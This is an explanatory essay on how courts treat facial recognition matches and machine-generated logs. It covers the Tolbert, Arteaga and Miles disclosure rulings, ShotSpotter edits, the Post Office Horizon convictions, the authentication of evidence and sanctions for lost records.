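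The trial court suppressed the evidence a second time, and the State appealed again. Hoodline's *Cleveland cops go all in on face scans* (2026) described that appeal as undecided in June 2026.

Prosecutors say the match was only one part of a larger investigation, according to Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition*. They also argue that the warrant did not need the disputed paragraph, because detectives had seen the man use a front door that leads only to Apartment 1. In its *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed in support of Tolbert, the ACLU replies that the affidavit did not specify where the door led. The affidavit described a three-storey building with several homes, so only the "identification" pointed to Apartment 1. The Fusion Center had called Tolbert a "likely match" in its own email.

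The ACLU has the better argument about what the affidavit said, but a judge who had known about the door, the warning and the other photos might still have signed the warrant. Even a perfect face match would only have identified the man in the shop. Police linked him to the shooting by his clothes, build and walk, and the affidavit disclosed that comparison.

Prosecutors in Tolbert's case say that the gun in his apartment is the one that killed Story. If they are right, suppressing it because an affidavit left out a few sentences could keep a jury from seeing the best evidence against a murderer. A full log attached to the application would have protected the prosecution as well as Tolbert.

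### What the defence receives

Francisco Arteaga's case began with a robbery at a New Jersey shop in November 2019. A state intelligence centre ran a facial recognition search on a still from the surveillance video, found no match, and offered to try again with a better picture. Detectives instead sent all the footage to the New York police. An officer there chose another still, ran a search and named Arteaga as a "possible match". Two shop employees then picked him from photo line-ups.

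The defendant's lawyers asked for 13 items about the New York search. Prosecutors supplied two: the matched photograph with its score, and the first ten candidates with theirs. The trial judge refused to order the rest. She reasoned that the search had produced only a picture of someone who looked like the robber, and that the witnesses had provided the grounds for arrest.

The New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision in *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023) and ordered prosecutors to produce the other 11. If the software had picked the wrong man, the witnesses had looked at a line-up that did not contain the robber. Details of the search could therefore help Arteaga question the identifications, criticise the investigation and point to another suspect. Prosecutors called this speculation, but the court answered that nobody could know whether the material would help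 him without seeing it.

The court treated the New York police as part of the prosecution team, even though they belonged to another state, because they had run the search at New Jersey's request. Prosecutors therefore had to get the records themselves rather than leave Arteaga to subpoena them. The court did not exclude the identifications, because it found the line-up procedure flawed but not unreliable enough to keep them from a jury.

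Defence lawyers in other cases began to copy the list. Tybear Miles, charged with a murder in Jersey City, asked for the same 13 items word for word, and the trial judge ordered the disclosure of all of them. In June 2026 the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously rejected this use of *Arteaga* as a checklist. The court held in *State v. Tybear Miles* (Fasciale, 2026) that what a defendant may see depends on the case.

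| Item | *Arteaga* (2023) | *Miles* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Software's name, maker and version | Ordered | Ordered |
| Source code | Ordered | Not without a specific need |
| Facial measurements the software uses, and their weights | Ordered | Not specifically addressed |
| Error rates and test results | Ordered | Ordered, at least where public |
| Original and edited probe images | Ordered | Ordered |
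| Matched photograph and candidate list | Already supplied | Partly supplied |
| Meaning of the scores | Ordered | Ordered |
| Information about the database | Ordered | Ordered |
| Analyst's report, name and training | Ordered | Ordered |

The New Jersey court decided what Miles should receive, and added that such basic information will be the minimum for a fair trial "in most cases". EPIC's *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026), a summary by a privacy group that took part in the case, describes the ruling a little more broadly, saying that the state must disclose any use of facial recognition in its criminal investigations.

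An informant who had watched video from near the scene gave police Miles's nickname and Instagram account, and police searched with his profile picture. One search ranked Miles eighth out of ten, while another put five different pictures of him in the first five places. The two searches may have used different software, databases or versions of the picture, and nobody can explain why the results differed without those basic details.

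Prosecutors argued that the informant's tip would have led them to Miles anyway. Later, his sister and former girlfriend recognised him in footage from about 90 minutes before the shooting. That is good evidence that he was in the area, much better than a face search. But nobody identified him as the gunman, and several other men were nearby.

### Source code and trade secrets

Companies that sell face recognition software treat its source code as a trade secret. In *Miles*, the New Jersey State Association of Chiefs of Police (NJSACOP, 2025) opposed releasing it because the software had played a minimal role and prosecutors did not plan to present the search at trial. Arteaga's expert had argued for release, saying that nobody could judge how reliable the software's result was without knowing how it worked and what data its makers had trained it on.

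The court settled this with the procedure from *State v. Pickett* (2021), an earlier New Jersey case about DNA software. The side that wants to keep the code secret must first show good cause. The defendant must then show a "particularized need", and the judge considers how specific the request is, whether an expert supports it, and whether a protective order could prevent leaks. Arteaga had a detailed statement from an expert, but Miles did not, and his lawyer told the court he wasn't sure the code would help.

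This order seems sensible. Code can contain bugs, and a company shouldn't be able to hide one that put somebody in jail. But a neural network's behaviour depends mostly on numbers it learned in training, so a lawyer could read every line of code without finding out why two faces scored 4.91. She would often learn more by running the same version on hundreds of similar pictures of known people. She can only ask for that test if she knows the version, the settings and the picture.

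A single identification may involve several systems. After a shooting in Washington, DC, in June 2026, police ran a suspect's face through Clearview, ran the resulting picture through their own mugshot database, and then held a photo line-up. Biometric Update's *Judge orders disclosure of Clearview AI role in DC facial recognition arrest* reports that the defence lawyer told a hearing she had never heard of this. The judge told prosecutors to get the details from the police and share them. A log of the mugshot search alone would omit the Clearview search, where an error was most likely because Clearview searches 70 billion pictures.

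None of these rights helps a defendant who doesn't know that a search took place. The ACLU's brief cites a Washington Post investigation of more than 1,000 cases in 15 states, which found that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the searches. News 5 Cleveland's *Northeast Ohio police lean more on facial recognition technology* reports that the Fusion Center ran 975 searches in nearly six months under a county contract for 158 police agencies, which officials would not name. A defence lawyer should therefore ask in every case whether any agency ran a search, and request the records of all searches, including those that found nothing. Arteaga's lawyers could use the first, failed search to argue that the result depended on which still an officer chose.

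### Showing that a log is genuine

In US federal courts, the side offering a log as evidence must produce enough evidence for a jury to find that the log is what that side claims it is. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets this requirement, called authentication, and the standard is low. An engineer can meet it by describing how the system makes its records and showing that the process gives accurate results.

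Since 2017, Federal Rule of Evidence 902 has often allowed a written certificate to replace the witness who would authenticate a log in court. One part of the rule covers records that an electronic system generates, and another covers copies of data. For a copy, a qualified person can certify that its hash matches the original's. The other side must get notice and a fair chance to object.

Even after a log is authenticated, hearsay rules can keep parts of it out of evidence. These rules restrict the use of statements people made outside court to prove that what they said is true. A similarity score is usually not hearsay, because no person stated it. A reviewer's note that "both men have a notch in the left ear" is a person's statement, so it needs an exception, such as the one for routine business records.

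Whether the note can be used in court depends partly on who offers it. If the arrested man sues the city, he can generally use the note against it, because the reviewer is a city employee and the note is about her work. If prosecutors want to use the note to convict him, the Constitution may require them to call the reviewer so that his lawyer can question her. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not rely on laboratory certificates in place of the analysts who had signed them.

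### When people change the machine's answer

Michael Williams spent nearly a year in a Chicago jail on a murder charge. Police accused him of shooting a passenger in his car in May 2020, but he said the shot had come from another vehicle. The evidence included an alert from ShotSpotter, a company that uses microphones to detect gunfire.

Williams's lawyers said in a motion that the software first classified the sound as a firework, and an employee changed that to a gunshot. Months later, they said, another employee's report moved the sound's location to a different street address, near where a camera had recorded Williams's car. They asked the judge to examine whether the method was scientifically valid. Prosecutors instead withdrew the ShotSpotter evidence, and in July 2021 they dropped the case for lack of evidence.

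ShotSpotter denied altering anything to suit the police. It said that its human reviewers routinely classify sounds, and that the alert and the later report gave essentially the same coordinates for the shot, with only the street address changed.

A log with the raw coordinates, both addresses, the name of each person who made a change and the reason could have settled most of this argument. The change from firework to gunshot is harder to judge, because a trained listener may be right to overrule the software. But a correction that an analyst makes within a minute, before knowing anything about a suspect, deserves more trust than one made after police have charged somebody, and a jury can use the times in the log to see when the correction was made.

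### A genuine record of a wrong answer

Authentication can show that a log contains what the software produced, but not that the software was right. If a face search gives an innocent man the top score, the authentic log will still contain his name, the right time and a valid hash.

Britain's Post Office scandal shows the harm that can follow when courts rely on faulty computer records. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in post offices, many because an accounting system called Horizon showed money missing from their branches. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and that staff at Fujitsu, which built it, could change branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

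English law had made these prosecutions easier. A 1984 statute required anyone offering a computer record as evidence to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and since 2000 courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence that it wasn't. A branch manager accused of theft therefore had to find signs of a fault in a system she could not inspect. Fujitsu held the records that might have shown a fault, and the Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had often failed to obtain or disclose them.

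The presumption saves time when nobody has a real reason to doubt a record, as with the date on most emails. It works badly when the accused says the system is wrong and the prosecution has all the evidence about the system. The Ministry of Justice asked for views on reforming the presumption between January and April 2025. Any new rule needs a sensible limit on which evidence it covers, since almost all evidence now passes through a computer and the courts could not function if every text message required a full technical inquiry.

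In the United States, the proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would hold machine output offered without an expert witness to the standard that courts apply to experts, which requires sufficient data, reliable methods, and a reliable application of those methods to the case. Output from simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The federal rules committee published the draft in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. Under the normal timetable, the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

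Rule 707 would have little effect on most face searches, because prosecutors seldom offer the results at trial. In Arteaga's case they planned to rely on the two witnesses, and in Tolbert's they told the court they would not present the match to a jury. The software's result affects who police put in a line-up or whose home they search, and both happen before a rule about trial evidence would apply.

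### When the log is missing

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) covers lost electronic records in civil cases. It applies if a party should have kept a record for expected litigation, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and cannot restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as letting the parties tell the jury about the loss.

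The most severe sanctions require a finding that the party that lost the record intended to deprive the other side of it. The judge may then tell jurors to presume that the record was unfavourable to that party, or decide the whole case against it. Someone who shreds a document to keep it out of court probably expected it to hurt their case, but a record lost because someone forgot to switch off a deletion schedule may have helped the party that lost it. The rule's drafters also feared that harsh penalties for carelessness would push organisations to keep everything for ever.

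The result is hard on someone like Robert Dillon, whose search took place two and a half years before he sued. If an agency had deleted his log on a fixed schedule before it had any reason to expect a lawsuit, Rule 37(e) would probably give him no remedy. The rule would not automatically apply even if the agency had broken a separate retention law. An agency that let the deletion run after receiving his lawyer's letter would face a greater risk of sanctions, and a judge might infer intent if someone had noticed and done nothing.

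Criminal courts have reached different results. The New Jersey Appellate Division described an earlier drink-driving case where a private company maintained the breath-testing machines and routine recalibration erased their data. The court in that earlier case found no violation, because the state did not control the company's repair records and the defendant should have subpoenaed them. A face recognition vendor could make the same argument about logs that only it holds.

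In 2020, an analyst in Minnesota ran a face recognition search for a burglar, looked through 20 booking photos and passed on the name of Gerald Archambault, but did not keep the results. A judge excluded the face recognition evidence in 2024 because he found that neither the software nor the process was reliably accurate. He therefore did not need to rule on what prosecutors had failed to disclose. The case continued because somebody had independently named Archambault in a tip.

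The record in *Miles* is incomplete. Prosecutors produced printouts of two searches, but the State Police said they had no record of any request. Nobody had established who ran the searches or on which system. Fasciale left the trial judge to choose a remedy if the rest of the record was never found.

### The log in a wrongful-arrest suit

In her suit against Fargo and its detective, Angela Lipps alleges that investigators relied on the face match despite evidence that she was in Tennessee at the time of the thefts (Agraz, 2026, *Tennessee Grandmother Jailed Nearly Six Months After AI Facial Recognition Match*). A court could use a complete set of logs, if one existed, to answer some of the questions in a case like hers.

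| Question | What a complete log could establish | What would still need testimony |
|---|---|---|
| What did police search with? | The photo from the fake ID, and whether anyone also searched with the banks' surveillance pictures | Why Fargo's detectives assumed that West Fargo had done so |
| What did the detective have? | Each file he received or opened before he applied for the warrant | Whether he saw that the faces differed |
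| What did the judge have? | The affidavit and everything attached to it | Anything the detective explained aloud |
| Why did she stay in jail? | When each agency received word of her arrest | Why nobody acted on it |
| Was this normal in Fargo? | How often detectives sought warrants without independent evidence | Whether commanders knew and accepted it |

Which files the detective opened matters because a claim over a misleading affidavit depends partly on his state of mind. If the log showed that he opened a surveillance picture of a woman who looked nothing like Lipps ten minutes before he swore his affidavit, a jury could infer that he had serious doubts and hid them. He might answer that he had looked only at her coat, and jurors would have to decide whether to believe him. If the log showed that he never opened the picture, it would support a claim that he was careless but weaken a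 claim that he lied.

Normal practice determines whether the city itself has to pay. Under American civil rights law, a city is liable for an officer's constitutional violation only if the plaintiff shows that a city policy or custom caused it. One search log can't show a custom, but several years of logs might, especially alongside testimony like the Reno officer's about accepting matches from businesses. The *Osorio* ruling helps plaintiffs least on this point because it concerned one detective's affidavit.

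If Lipps wins, the jury will also have to decide how much to award for her 163 days in jail. Jail records can prove the dates, but the jury will depend on testimony from Lipps and the people who know her to understand how those days affected her.
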